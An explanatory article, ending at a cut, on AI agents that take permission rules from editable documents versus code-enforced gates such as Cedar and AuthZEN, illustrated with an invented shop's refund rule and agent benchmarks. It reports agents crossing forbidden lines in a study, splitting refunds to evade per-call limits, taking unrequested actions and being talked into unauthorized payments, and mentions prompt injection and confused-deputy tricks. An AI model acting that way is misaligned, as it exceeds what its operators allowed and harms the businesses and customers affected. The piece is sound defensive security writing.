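# AI agents that take their permission rules from editable documents

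## What does it mean for an agent to read its own permission rules?

An AI agent is a language model that can act by calling software tools, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. An agent can look up an order, delete a file or refund a customer, so someone has to decide what it may do and when. Some organizations write these rules in ordinary language and keep them in a wiki, a company handbook or an instruction file. The agent reads the relevant passage and decides for itself whether the rule allows what it is about to do. The older approach is to write permissions as code, which a separate program evaluates before any action runs.

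Take a shop, invented for the purpose, where an agent handles customer support. The shop's wiki has a page on refunds:

> Support may refund up to $200. Larger refunds need a manager's approval, except for goods damaged in transit.

A customer writes that a $350 lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for a refund. The steps between that message and the shop's payment system depend on which of the two approaches the shop has chosen.

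### How a model comes to act

A language model produces text using only what it learned in training and its current input text, which is called its context. The context of the shop's agent holds standing instructions, the customer's message, and a list of tools with a description of each. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives issuing refunds for a lost order as an example of such a tool.

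A tool call is a request by the model to use one of these tools. It is a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and some arguments, in this case perhaps "issue refund", an order number and the amount 350. No money has moved at this point. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's application (or, for some tools, the model provider's servers) receives the call, runs the refund program and puts the result back into the context. The model then produces its next output, which may be another tool call, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer.

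Ordinary software therefore runs between the model's request and the action. The application can run every tool call as it arrives, or check each one first. A gate is a point outside the model that every tool call must pass through and where software can block it. Developers can also use this software for milder controls than blocking. For example, if the application already knows which order the customer means, OpenAI advises leaving the order number out of the tool's arguments and supplying it in code. This also prevents the model from naming the wrong order.

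The application can load the rules into the context at the start of every session, which suits a short file. For a large collection, it usually relies on retrieval, in which software searches the document store (the editable texts that contain the agent's rules) and places the passages it finds in the context. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of support agents in a simulated bank, has a store of 698 documents. Some are step-by-step protocols that branch depending on the state of the customer's account and name the tool for each step. The shop's agent has an easier search because it is looking for a page about refunds.

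### Authorization and its four jobs

Authorization is the decision whether a given party may perform a given action on a given thing. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes it from authentication, which establishes who is asking. After the shop's payment system verifies that a request comes from the support agent, it must still determine whether to grant the request.

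Put mathematically, authorization is a function with two possible values:

*f*(situation, action) = permit or deny

Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, an industry standard for software that makes such decisions, divide the input more finely. It consists of a subject who wants to act, an action, a resource to act on, and optional circumstances such as the time of day. (The standard's name for the circumstances is "context", which has nothing to do with a model's context.) The output is true or false. For the shop, the subject is the support agent, the action is a refund of *x* dollars and the resource is an order. On the most natural reading, the wiki page then describes this function:

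*f* = permit if *x* ≤ 200, or a manager has approved, or the damage happened in transit; otherwise deny

With *x* = 350 and no manager in sight, the answer turns entirely on how the lamp broke.

Using such a function involves writing the rule, storing it, deciding cases under it, and enforcing each decision by allowing or stopping the action. Hu and colleagues divide these jobs among separate parts of a system. People create and test rules through one component, which also stores them in a repository. A second component decides each case, and a third enforces the decision. Gazitt and colleagues wrote their standard so that decision and enforcement software from different suppliers could work together.

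| Job | When rules are code | When the agent reads the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A programmer, working from what managers want | Anyone who can edit the page |
| Storing | A repository of formal rules | The document store |
| Deciding | A policy engine, the program that evaluates formal rules | The model, from the passages in its context |
| Enforcing | The gate | The model, by making the tool call or holding it back |

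An agent that reads its own permission rules both decides whether an action is allowed and is the only thing that enforces the decision. A "deny" is just a tool call that the model does not make.

### The $350 lamp, decided twice

Suppose first that the shop has put its rule into code. A programmer has rewritten the wiki sentence in a formal language for permissions. Because a formal rule can test only facts that some system records, the programmer had to decide which recorded fact would count as damage in transit, and chose a field in the order record that is true when the carrier has filed a damage report.

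When the customer's message comes in, the model makes a tool call for a $350 refund. The gate holds the call and sends the details to the policy engine, which compares the amount with the limit, finds no approval, and checks the damage field. If the carrier has filed a report, the engine returns "permit" and the payment goes out. If not, it returns "deny", and the model can explain the refusal to the customer or take it to a manager. The engine doesn't use what the customer wrote about the cracked base, so without a carrier report the payment fails even if the model fully believes the customer.

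Suppose instead that the agent reads the rule. It searches the wiki, and the refund page is added to its context alongside the complaint. The amount is over $200 and nobody has approved it, but a base that was cracked on arrival sounds like damage in transit, so the exception seems to apply. The model makes the refund call, and the application, which has no gate, pays. Because the page doesn't specify what counts as proof, another model might first have checked the carrier's record or asked for a photograph, and the same model might have passed the case to a manager on another day.

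The model computes something closer to *g*(context), not *f*, where the context includes the wiki page, the customer's tone, the earlier messages and whatever else the search returned. A change in any of these can change the output even when the facts about the lamp stay the same. Models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so *g* may give different answers to the same context.

Whether the policy engine or the agent that reads the wiki gets the better result depends on how the lamp broke. If it broke in the van and the carrier never filed a report, the policy engine turns away a customer whom the shop meant to pay. If the customer dropped it at home and lied about it, the agent makes the mistake.

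### Where written rules live

The shop's wiki is a knowledge base, a store of documents that people mostly wrote for other people, and so is a company handbook. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of office agents built around operating procedures of 20 to 124 pages, in PDF, Word and HTML. The procedures cover, for example, who may authorize a dismissal and when an invoice needs a second signature. If a colleague emails the agent and asks it to process a dismissal today, whether it may comply depends on a paragraph in the procedures that the email doesn't mention.

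Many firms have no tidy handbook. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) simulates an online retailer whose support rules are scattered across case transcripts, old emails, website captures and slide decks. Some of these records contradict each other, and a few rules are unwritten and known only to the operations lead.

Agents that write software usually take their rules from an instruction file inside the project. AGENTS.md is an open format for such files, now overseen by a body under the Linux Foundation and used by over 60,000 open-source projects. It is ordinary text with light formatting and no required fields. Developers mostly use it for build commands and coding style, but they sometimes include permissions too. CLAUDE.md is the equivalent file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 passages containing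 words such as "must" and "never". A language model classed 870 of these passages as security rules.

A large project can have many instruction files, and tools handle conflicts between them differently. Under the AGENTS.md convention, the file closest to the code being edited takes precedence, and a direct instruction from the user overrides every file. Claude Code joins the CLAUDE.md files it finds into one text, and Anthropic warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

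Agents also write rules for themselves. Claude Code saves notes on its user's corrections and preferences and loads them at the start of each conversation. *PolicyBank* (2026) applies the idea to company policy. After each task, the agent reviews what happened and considers whether to add or revise a policy note, and it searches its notes before helping with a new request. In the shop, a manager might once tell the agent that the cracked lamp counts as transit damage. If the agent saves a note and applies it to a chipped vase the next month, it is writing the rules as well as deciding how they apply and enforcing them.

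### Why organizations use written rules

Organizations have agents read permission rules from documents mostly because they already have the documents. Hu and colleagues observed, years before anyone deployed agents of this sort, that many enterprises have policies on who may do what, but seldom in a form that a machine can enforce. Converting them is slow, because somebody has to list every fact a decision could depend on and every operation the rules allow, and then get departments to agree on terms when one says "Job Lead" and another says "Task Lead" for the same role. An agent that can read the policies can start from the existing wiki.

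Written rules are also easy to change, even for people who do not program. If the support manager wants the limit at $250, the manager edits one number, and the agent uses the new limit in the next conversation where it retrieves the page. If the rules were in code, a programmer would have to make the change.

Ordinary language can also express rules that no simple pattern can capture. Yan gives the example of a rule never to put customer secrets in logs. Applying it requires judging what counts as a secret and whether a given output is a log. Language can also include reasons. The shop's manager could add to the refund page that customers should not have to wait because of a carrier's mistake. A model could use that sentence to handle a parcel that sat in a flooded depot, a case that nobody considered when writing the page. In formal code, the reason would be a comment, which the policy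 engine skips.

The value of this last advantage depends on how well models judge such cases. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that rules in CLAUDE.md and similar files are easy to write but rely on the model to comply with them.

### Text that influences, and a check that the model cannot skip

Two rules in Yan's collection look alike but can't be enforced the same way. One forbids the agent to run a certain command that opens a project's stored credentials. The other forbids it to commit secrets or tokens, that is, to save them into the project's history. Claude Code has a built-in setting that can block the command before it runs. It has none that can check a commit for secrets, so that rule depends on the model to follow it unless the team adds its own scanner. A developer can easily miss this difference, because both rules are plain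 sentences in the same sort of file and nothing there marks which one the software can enforce.

Yan estimates that only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules have a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match must be. The method found about two thirds of the security rules in the files that a human checked in full, so the estimate describes the rules it found and may not hold for those it missed. The estimate also counts controls even if nobody has switched them on.

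Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction between permission rules, which the Claude Code software enforces, and the text in CLAUDE.md, which shapes what the model tries to do. Panavas and colleagues reached a similar view of handbooks after reading through failed runs. The agents could find and quote the handbook, but it functioned as "one more retrieved source" whose influence faded as the task went on.

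In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared a rules file with a gate that blocks forbidden requests. Coding agents worked on small projects that contained temptations, such as an access token with far wider powers than the task required. Agents tried to cross a forbidden line in five of the 90 runs with a gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. With no gate, and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate at these boundaries, and five attempts are too few to show whether the file made agents behave better. The gate's effect does not depend on these counts, because it stopped the requests it was built to stop regardless of what the agent had read.

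So a firm sentence on the shop's wiki can make the model less likely to attempt a wrongful $350 tool call, though how much less depends on the model and everything else in its context. A gate may not make the attempt less likely, but it makes the call fail, provided someone has managed to write the condition as code.

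## How does authorization enforced in code work?

The gate and the policy engine come from work on shared computers in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine at the same time. Anderson (1972) reported in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that commercial systems could not withstand a user who deliberately attacked them. Their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental, and every known team that tested such a system by trying to break into it had succeeded.

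This work produced the reference monitor, a piece of software that every program must go through to reach a file or device. It compares each attempt with a set of rules. It has to check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

In the shop, the gate and the policy engine form a reference monitor for tool calls, and the model takes the place of the user the Air Force could not trust. The Amazon Web Services post *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. A model can invent harmful actions without showing any uncertainty, and attackers can plant instructions in the text it reads.

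### From design principles to policy languages

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that engineers still use. One is complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. Another, now usually called default deny, is to refuse access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor default deny because it makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty rule that grants access tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain, whereas a faulty rule that blocks access tends to let people in, and nobody may notice.

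Later systems changed how people express the rules. Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, such as support or manager, and roles to people. Attribute-based access control, the subject of Hu and colleagues' guide, tests recorded facts about the person, the object and the circumstances. The shop's refund rule needs both because it depends on whether someone is support staff or a manager, the amount, and the condition of the goods.

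Programmers often wrote such tests directly into their applications. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problems with a small program for shared to-do lists. The code that opens a list refuses anyone who is not an administrator, the list's owner, a reader or an editor. A programmer could easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly. An auditor has to read the application's code to find out who can read a list, and adding a new role means editing that code in several places. The alternative is policy-as-code, where the rules are kept in separate files, in a language made for the purpose, and the application calls a policy engine for each decision.

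XACML, a standard for writing access rules in XML, defined separate decision and enforcement points. Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, uses its own language, Rego, which Cutler and colleagues describe as based on Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Cedar is a newer, narrower language that AWS developed and released as open source. In tests on three example applications, Cedar's developers found it 43 to 81 times faster than Rego. The larger difference is that people can prove more about a set of rules written in Cedar, because it leaves out general loops and other features that would make exact analysis impossible. Leaving them out also makes Cedar less expressive.

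### How Cedar reaches a decision

A request to Cedar has the same four parts as one in the standard by Gazitt and colleagues, except that Cedar calls the subject the principal. The context can hold the amount of money as well as circumstances such as the time. Cedar also gets access to the application's records about principals and resources, such as the price of an order or the groups a person belongs to.

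Each rule begins with its effect, either "permit" or "forbid". Its scope then states which principals, actions and resources the rule covers. Optional conditions follow, introduced by "when" or "unless". A rule matches a request if the request fits the scope, every "when" condition is true and every "unless" condition is false.

The engine goes through these steps:

1. It selects the rules whose scope could cover the request. Cutler and colleagues proved that the rules it skips could not have matched.
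2. It evaluates each selected rule separately. If evaluating a rule causes an error, for instance because the rule refers to a field that doesn't exist, the engine ignores that rule.
3. It collects the matching "forbid" rules in a set *F* and the matching "permit" rules in a set *P*.
4. It allows the request if *F* is empty and *P* is not. Otherwise it denies the request.

In symbols:

allow ⇔ *F* = ∅ and *P* ≠ ∅

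If no rule matches a request, *P* is empty, so the request is denied by default. A single matching "forbid" overrides any number of matching permits. The order of the rules doesn't matter because the formula depends only on which rules match, and no rule can change the data or affect another rule's result.

### The refund rule in Cedar

A programmer might encode the refund rule from the shop's wiki like this:

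```
// R1: small refunds
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"Refund",
        resource is Order)
when { context.amount <= 200 };

// R2: larger refunds with a manager's approval
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
        action == Action::"Refund",
        resource is Order)
when { context.amount <= resource.approvedUpTo };

// R3: goods damaged in transit
permit (principal == Agent::"support",
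        action == Action::"Refund",
        resource is Order)
when { resource.carrierReportedDamage };

// R4: never more than the customer paid
forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"Refund",
        resource is Order)
when { context.amount > resource.pricePaid };
```

The amount comes from the agent's tool call, and everything that starts with "resource" comes from the shop's record of the order. The field "approvedUpTo" is zero until a manager approves something. (Cedar's ordinary numbers are integers, so a real shop would probably count in cents.)

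R4, which stops a refund from exceeding the price, has no counterpart on the wiki page. The manager who wrote the page left it out because no employee would need to be told. But R3 sets no limit on the amount, so without R4 the agent could refund $5,000 for a cracked $350 lamp.

Here is how the four rules apply to three requests:

| Request | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
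| $350 for the lamp, with no approval and no carrier report | 350 ≤ 200: no | 350 ≤ 0: no | no | 350 > 350: no | Deny |
| The same refund after a manager approves up to $350 | 350 ≤ 200: no | 350 ≤ 350: yes | no | 350 > 350: no | Allow |
| $180 for an $80 vase, with a carrier report | 180 ≤ 200: yes | 180 ≤ 0: no | yes | 180 > 80: yes | Deny |

The unapproved lamp refund fails because no rule permits it, even though none forbids it. The vase refund matches two permit rules but fails because it also matches R4, which forbids it.

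R3 is where the programmer had to interpret the wiki page. The programmer used the carrier's damage report, but could have used a box that customers tick on a complaint form or the result of an inspection after the lamp is returned. The page allows all three, but which customers get paid depends on the choice. Using the carrier's report excludes honest customers whose carrier filed nothing, while using the form would mean paying anyone willing to tick the box. An inspection would make everyone wait, and it might not reveal whether the base cracked in the van or on the customer's floor.

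The programmer's choice exists only in the code. A support manager who reads the wiki would still see "damaged in transit" and might not know that the shop now applies a stricter test.

### What each guarantee assumes

Given the same request, records and rules, Cedar always returns the same decision. This helps only if the facts are right, and some of them come from the model. AWS notes that, for a rule on bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from a signed token that the model can't alter, but the model fills in the order quantity and product types when it makes the tool call.

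The shop's programmer has to watch for the same thing. If R3 tested an argument called "damagedInTransit" in the tool call, the model would decide whether the lamp broke in the van, as it did when it read the wiki, and the engine would only pass its answer along. Even with R3 as written, the model could supply the number of another order that does have a carrier report. This is a stronger reason for OpenAI's advice to supply the order number in code.

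AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a gateway between the agent and its tools. Once a developer attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. It also leaves any tool that the rules would always deny off the list of tools it sends the agent. The gateway controls only the calls that go through it. If the shop's agent also had the payment system's password and a tool for sending arbitrary web requests, it could pay refunds without going through the gateway.

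Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a system that stores the result of a check to save time can keep using that result after the authority behind it is gone. If a manager approves the lamp refund and then withdraws the approval, a gate that reuses a stored "permit" would still pay the refund.

**Safe behavior when something breaks.** A permit that causes an error is safe under default deny because it grants nothing. A "forbid" rule that causes an error is more dangerous because the engine leaves it out of the decision, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Saltzer and Schroeder described this asymmetry. Suppose the vase was a gift and its order record has no price. R4 then fails with an error, the engine ignores it, and R1 and R3 allow the $180 refund.

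Cedar has a validator that finds most such mistakes before anyone uses the rules. It checks the rules against a schema, in which the programmer lists the fields each kind of record has and which of them may be missing. According to Cedar's security documentation, rules that pass validation cause no such errors as long as the requests and records match the schema. If the schema lists the price as optional, the validator rejects R4 until the programmer adds a check that the price exists. If the schema lists the price as required but the gift order has none, validation does not prevent the error.

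Cutler and colleagues wrote a precise model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved that the model has properties such as default deny. Trying to prove these properties exposed several bugs. They also run randomly generated rules and requests through both the Lean model and the production software and compare the results, which has uncovered nearly two dozen more. Few organizations could test their own permission code this thoroughly. However, the proofs cover only Cedar's engine, so they would still hold if R1 had a limit of $2,000.

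**Review and testing of changes.** Because the rules are text in a repository, colleagues can review a change before it takes effect, and automated tests can check it against sample requests. But an added condition can appear to tighten a rule when it actually loosens it. AWS gives the example of a discount rule with an exception for limited-edition products. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which didn't qualify under the old rule, now gets the discount. Tests would catch this only if they included such an order.

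**Analysis of a whole rule set.** Formal analysis can check a rule set against every possible request at once. Software translates the rules into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare an old rule set with a new one, the solver searches for a request that one allows and the other denies. It finds such a request if and only if one exists, and the problem is decidable, meaning that a procedure can always settle it. In Cutler and colleagues' tests, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

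In one example, one rule lets everybody create to-do lists and view their own, and a "forbid" rule stops interns from creating any. A programmer tries to merge the two into a single "permit" rule that excludes interns. The solver returns a concrete case of an intern who could view their own lists under the old rules but can't under the new one.

The shop's programmer could use the solver to check whether R1, R2 and R3 ever allow a refund larger than the price. It would find an example, and once the programmer added R4, it would confirm that none remained. But the programmer has to think of that check, because the solver can compare formulas only with one another, not with what the manager had in mind. AWS runs some checks automatically, such as looking for rules that can never match (one of its examples requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum) and permits that a "forbid" cancels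 completely. R3 would pass these checks even without R4, because a rule that depends on a damage report is neither impossible nor always true.

### Standards for checking tool calls

An enforcement point built for one policy engine often could not use another. Curity's *OpenID Authorization Exchange (AuthZEN)* gives the example of one built for Open Policy Agent, which can't consult an XACML engine because the two use different request formats. The AuthZEN working group at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, set out to give all such software a common format, which became the Authorization API by Gazitt and colleagues. Jordan's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026) reports that the foundation's members approved the API as a final standard in January 2026, with 81 votes in favor, one against and 25 abstentions.

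The standard covers only the request the gate sends and the response it receives. Olivier, who co-chairs the working group, stresses that the standard is not a policy language and does not specify where an engine gets its information. The shop could keep its Cedar rules, or rewrite them in Rego, without replacing the gate.

Agents raise a further problem, because a tool call doesn't have the form of an authorization question. It has a tool name and some arguments, and nothing marks which argument identifies the resource. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, propose a solution for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The description of each tool would include a mapping, called COAZ, that shows how to turn a call into a question. For the shop's refund tool, it might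 work like this:

- The subject is the user on whose behalf the agent acts, taken from a signed access token.
- The action is the name of the tool.
- The resource is the order number in the call.
- The context includes the agent's identity, also from the token, and the amount.

The gate fills in the mapping, sends the question to the policy engine and runs the tool only if the answer is "permit". The draft also prohibits running the tool if the gate can't fill in the mapping or can't reach the engine. Some calls need more than one permission. To copy a file, for example, the agent needs permission both to read the original and to write to the destination.

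Naming the user and the agent separately helps prevent the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its own authority. The shop's agent may refund any order, so a customer could try to talk it into refunding someone else's order. R1 would allow that for a small amount, because it checks the agent but not the customer. If the request also named the customer, the programmer could add a rule that the order must belong to that customer.

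The draft has acknowledged gaps. The check happens only if a gate on the path reads the mapping, and software that doesn't know about COAZ ignores it, so a mapping in a tool description doesn't show that anything enforces it. In March 2026, *Updated COAZ proposal* (Auto De Medeiros, 2026) noted that some members wanted standard names for actions and resource types, which the draft did not provide. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) announced newer drafts on July 31 that partly address this by giving each MCP operation a default mapping, which individual tools can override. The working group was still asking for comments on these drafts.

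A second AuthZEN draft, *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), covers requests that need somebody's approval. It lets an engine mark a denial as one that the agent may ask to have reconsidered. The OpenID Foundation (2026) describes an agent that tries to pay a vendor more than a set limit. The engine denies the payment but indicates what is missing, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request. After a manager approves, the gate queries the engine again, and the payment proceeds only if the engine returns a new "permit". In the lamp example, the first row of the table would be the original denial, the manager's approval would change "approvedUpTo" to 350, and the second row would be the new decision.

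The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's core protocols, has received a similar proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). The proposal describes how existing identity standards could apply to agents and defines no new protocols.

### Limits of formal rules

A policy engine can use only the facts it receives. Gazitt and colleagues note that many engines keep no memory between requests and rely on the gate to supply everything relevant. In the shop, this leaves a loophole that R1 to R4 don't prevent. The agent can't refund $350 for the lamp without approval or a carrier report, but it can refund $200 and then another $150, because each refund is within the limit and neither exceeds the price. To close the loophole, the programmer would have to record how much the shop has already refunded on each order and test the total.

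An agent could find this loophole without any bad intent, by trying smaller amounts after a refusal. In a statement published by the OpenID Foundation, Nick Davis of the identity company Okta said that today's agents work around policy boundaries in increasingly complex ways. Okta sells access-control products and the statement includes no data, but a rule that limits each call separately clearly leaves room for such workarounds.

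An engine also enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrong rules to be common when people have to translate what they want into a very different kind of language. They wrote of such a user that "he will make errors". Cedar's syntax is fairly close to English, which should help, and AWS offers a tool in which a model drafts the rules from a plain description. With either, the shop's programmer would still have had to find out what counts as transit damage. The engine's mistakes are at least consistent, which makes them easier to diagnose than those of an agent that misreads the wiki in one conversation out of twenty. If R3 turns away every customer whose carrier filed no report, the complaints will have a pattern, and one edit will fix them all.

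Some rules can't be encoded directly. Suppose the manager adds to the wiki that support may offer reasonable compensation for a late delivery. Cedar can compare numbers and look things up in records, but it has no test for "reasonable". The programmer could replace the word with a fixed sum, say $20, which is easy to enforce but will sometimes be too much or too little. The engine could deny every such request until a manager approves it, which takes up the manager's time. Or a model could judge what is reasonable and pass its verdict to the engine as one more fact, but then the decision depends on the model again.

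AWS argues that natural language is too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure. That is a good reason to use code for a fixed limit such as the $200 in R1. But the ambiguity of "reasonable" was useful, because it let the manager leave the judgment to whoever was handling the case.

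## How do agents find and apply written rules, and how often do they get them right?

An agent can apply a rule only if the rule is in its context. A policy engine has all its rules before the first request arrives, but an agent that reads its rules has to find the relevant ones during the conversation and then work out what they require. In two large tests of this in simulated companies, the best models completed about a quarter of the tasks in the first half of 2026 and have since reached about half. Both tests also count many mistakes that break no rule about permissions, so the scores don't measure how often agents act without authorization.

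### Six steps from a complaint to a refund

Suppose the shop's wiki has grown to several hundred pages, too many for the agent to load at once. The customer with the cracked lamp has been asking when another order will arrive, and now also wants $350 back.

The agent first has to recognize that a rule may apply, and nothing forces it to search for one. A model learned in training how shops usually handle refunds, so it can produce a plausible answer or tool call without looking up the rule. It is more likely to miss a rule when the subject changes partway through a conversation. Sierra, the company behind *τ-Knowledge*, found that the weakest agents searched the simulated bank's documents once at the start and relied on those results, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer raised something new.

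Next the agent writes a query. "Refund for damaged item" would probably find the shop's refund page, while "broken lamp" might find instructions for changing a bulb. Agents also narrow the search too early. In one of the bank's tasks, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the bank's documents also describe referral bonuses for other accounts. Inefficient searches and unwarranted assumptions caused about 23 percent of the failures in the analysis that accompanies *τ-Knowledge*.

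The search software then ranks the passages and returns the top few (ten at a time in the bank's standard set-up). It ranks them by shared words or closeness of meaning, neither of which establishes whether a rule applies. The shop's page on clearance sales might forbid refunds on those goods but not resemble anything a customer would write. If that page ranks eleventh, the agent doesn't receive it.

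Even when an agent retrieves the relevant passages, it may have to reconcile them. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann et al., 2026) describes an agent that handles invoices that don't match the original order. One company document allows price differences under €250 from preferred suppliers. Another requires compliance review for price differences of any size on medical equipment. For a €100 difference on a hospital bed, the agent has to recognize that the compliance rule overrides the other. It might instead apply only the €250 limit, or follow an outdated copy that the search returned alongside the current rule.

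The agent must also match the rule to the facts, such as how the lamp broke. Agents sometimes simply take the customer's word. In another bank task, the system reports that a dispute over a payment is still under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money, and many agents credited the account without checking. (If the wording of a rule leaves the answer open, even a perfect reader has a problem.)

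Finally, an agent can find and understand the rules but still act wrongly. It may make its tool calls in an order that causes one to fail. For instance, the bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, but many agents handled the two requests in the order the customer made them. Agents also take actions that nobody requested. Sierra saw some correctly order a replacement card and then also file a fraud dispute.

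### A missed prohibition works like a permission

A failed search matters more for prohibitions than for permissions. Suppose a customer wants a $60 refund for a vase from the clearance sale. The search returns the refund page, which allows refunds up to $200, but misses the clearance page, which prohibits this one. The agent's context is now the same as if the shop had no clearance rule, so even the most careful reading will not reveal the mistake, and the agent pays the refund.

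In Cedar's test, *F* stood for the prohibitions that match a request and *P* for the permissions. If *R* is the set of rules that the search returned, an agent can at best apply that test to the rules it has:

allow ⇔ *F* ∩ *R* = ∅ and *P* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅

For the vase, *F* contains the clearance rule, but *R* contains none of the rules in *F*. Cedar has been proven to select every matching rule, but search software has no such guarantee.

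An agent might not check whether any rule permits an action. If a customer asks for a $30 voucher and no page mentions vouchers, a policy engine refuses because no rule permits it. A model that has a voucher tool, a friendly request and no rule against vouchers in its context may well issue one. The agent then allows whatever it finds no rule against, which is the reverse of default deny.

The shop could instruct the agent to act only after finding a passage that permits the action. If the model follows that instruction, this restores default deny in the voucher case. It doesn't help in the vase case, where the agent found a permission but not the exception. Putting exceptions on the same page as the rule, as the shop did with transit damage, helps more because the search then tends to return both. This is harder when different people own the rules. In the invoice example, the compliance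 department may not know that the purchasing team has a page on price differences.

These mistakes are also hard to notice afterward, because a customer who gets money by mistake has no reason to report it. Saltzer and Schroeder favored default deny because wrongly granted access is easy to miss in the same way.

### How small error rates add up

Each step can work well and the whole still fail often. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the search returns every rule the agent needs 98 percent of the time, and that the agent then reads and applies them correctly 97 percent of the time. The chance that one decision is right is

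0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.95

and the chance that ten independent decisions are all right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So an agent that errs on one decision in twenty would finish only six out of ten such jobs without a mistake.

This assumes that errors are independent. If the agent instead always fails on the same few difficult rules, its errors cluster in the jobs that involve those rules, and more of the other jobs have no errors. The shop would prefer clustered errors, because it could find the difficult rules and send those jobs to a person.

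The bank's tasks require 18.6 documents on average. An agent with a 98 percent chance of finding each one would have the complete set only about 69 percent of the time (0.98 to the power of 18.6). The measured rates for finding documents were much lower than 98 percent. Using the same search software, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57 percent of the documents it needed and GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning switched off, found 28 percent. Much therefore depends on how the model writes its queries and whether it tries again.

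### Searching a bank's documents

In each of the 97 tasks in *τ-Knowledge*, an agent serves a bank customer played by another model. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent can't use them unless it finds the right page. At the end, a program compares the bank's database with the state that correct handling would have produced, and the agent passes only if it made every required change and no others. Two people with customer service experience reviewed 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer's mistakes could have spoiled the task.

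Pass^1 is the share of tasks an agent completes on a single attempt, and pass^4 is the share it completes on all four attempts.

| Set-up | Model | Pass^1 | Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searches, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| Agent searches, later in 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Agent receives the right documents, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 26.8% |

(With a different search method, GPT-5.2 reached 13.4 percent on Pass^4 in March, the best result at the time.)

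Without documents, agents could guess almost none of the bank's rules. They passed about 2 percent of the tasks, thanks to two tasks that only check whether an agent invents information. With the whole collection loaded into the context, the best models still passed only about 12 percent. GPT-5.2, one of those models, passed twice as many when it had to search. Searching is therefore still useful when the whole wiki fits in the context, because the model has to pick out the few pages that matter.

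Agents failed about two thirds of the tasks even when they were given the right documents. Across the six model settings tested in March, the average score was 32 percent with the right documents supplied and 19 percent with the best search method, which let agents explore the documents as files with ordinary command-line tools. Perfect search would therefore have raised the average score by about 13 points.

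Some of those failures have nothing to do with permission. In one task, a customer wants the highest possible interest on savings and is willing to open other accounts to get it. Many agents recommended a savings account combined with a credit card that raises its rate, although another account paid more on its own. The advice was poor, but the bank's rules allowed it. Crediting a customer for a dispute that is still under review, however, is an unauthorized payment. Each counts as one failed task, so a Pass^1 of 37.4 percent doesn't mean that the agent broke the bank's rules in all of the other 62.6 percent.

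The Pass^4 scores show that errors are partly concentrated in particular tasks. If GPT-5.2 had had the same 25.5 percent chance of passing on every attempt at every task, it would have passed all four attempts on only 0.4 percent of tasks. It did so on 9.3 percent, so it handled some tasks reliably and others almost never. But nearly two thirds of its successes came on tasks that it also failed at least once in the four attempts. An organization that deployed the agent after one successful trial of such a task could expect it to fail some later attempts.

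Scores have risen quickly. On the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis runs using the same simulated bank, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3 percent, followed closely by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The best score is now twice that of March. Artificial Analysis ran its tests separately from Sierra, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, but the difference in testing is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

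GPT-5.5 improved partly by searching better. It made about 9 searches per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.2, and more often found the right internal document on the first try.

### Decisions with the rule and the facts supplied

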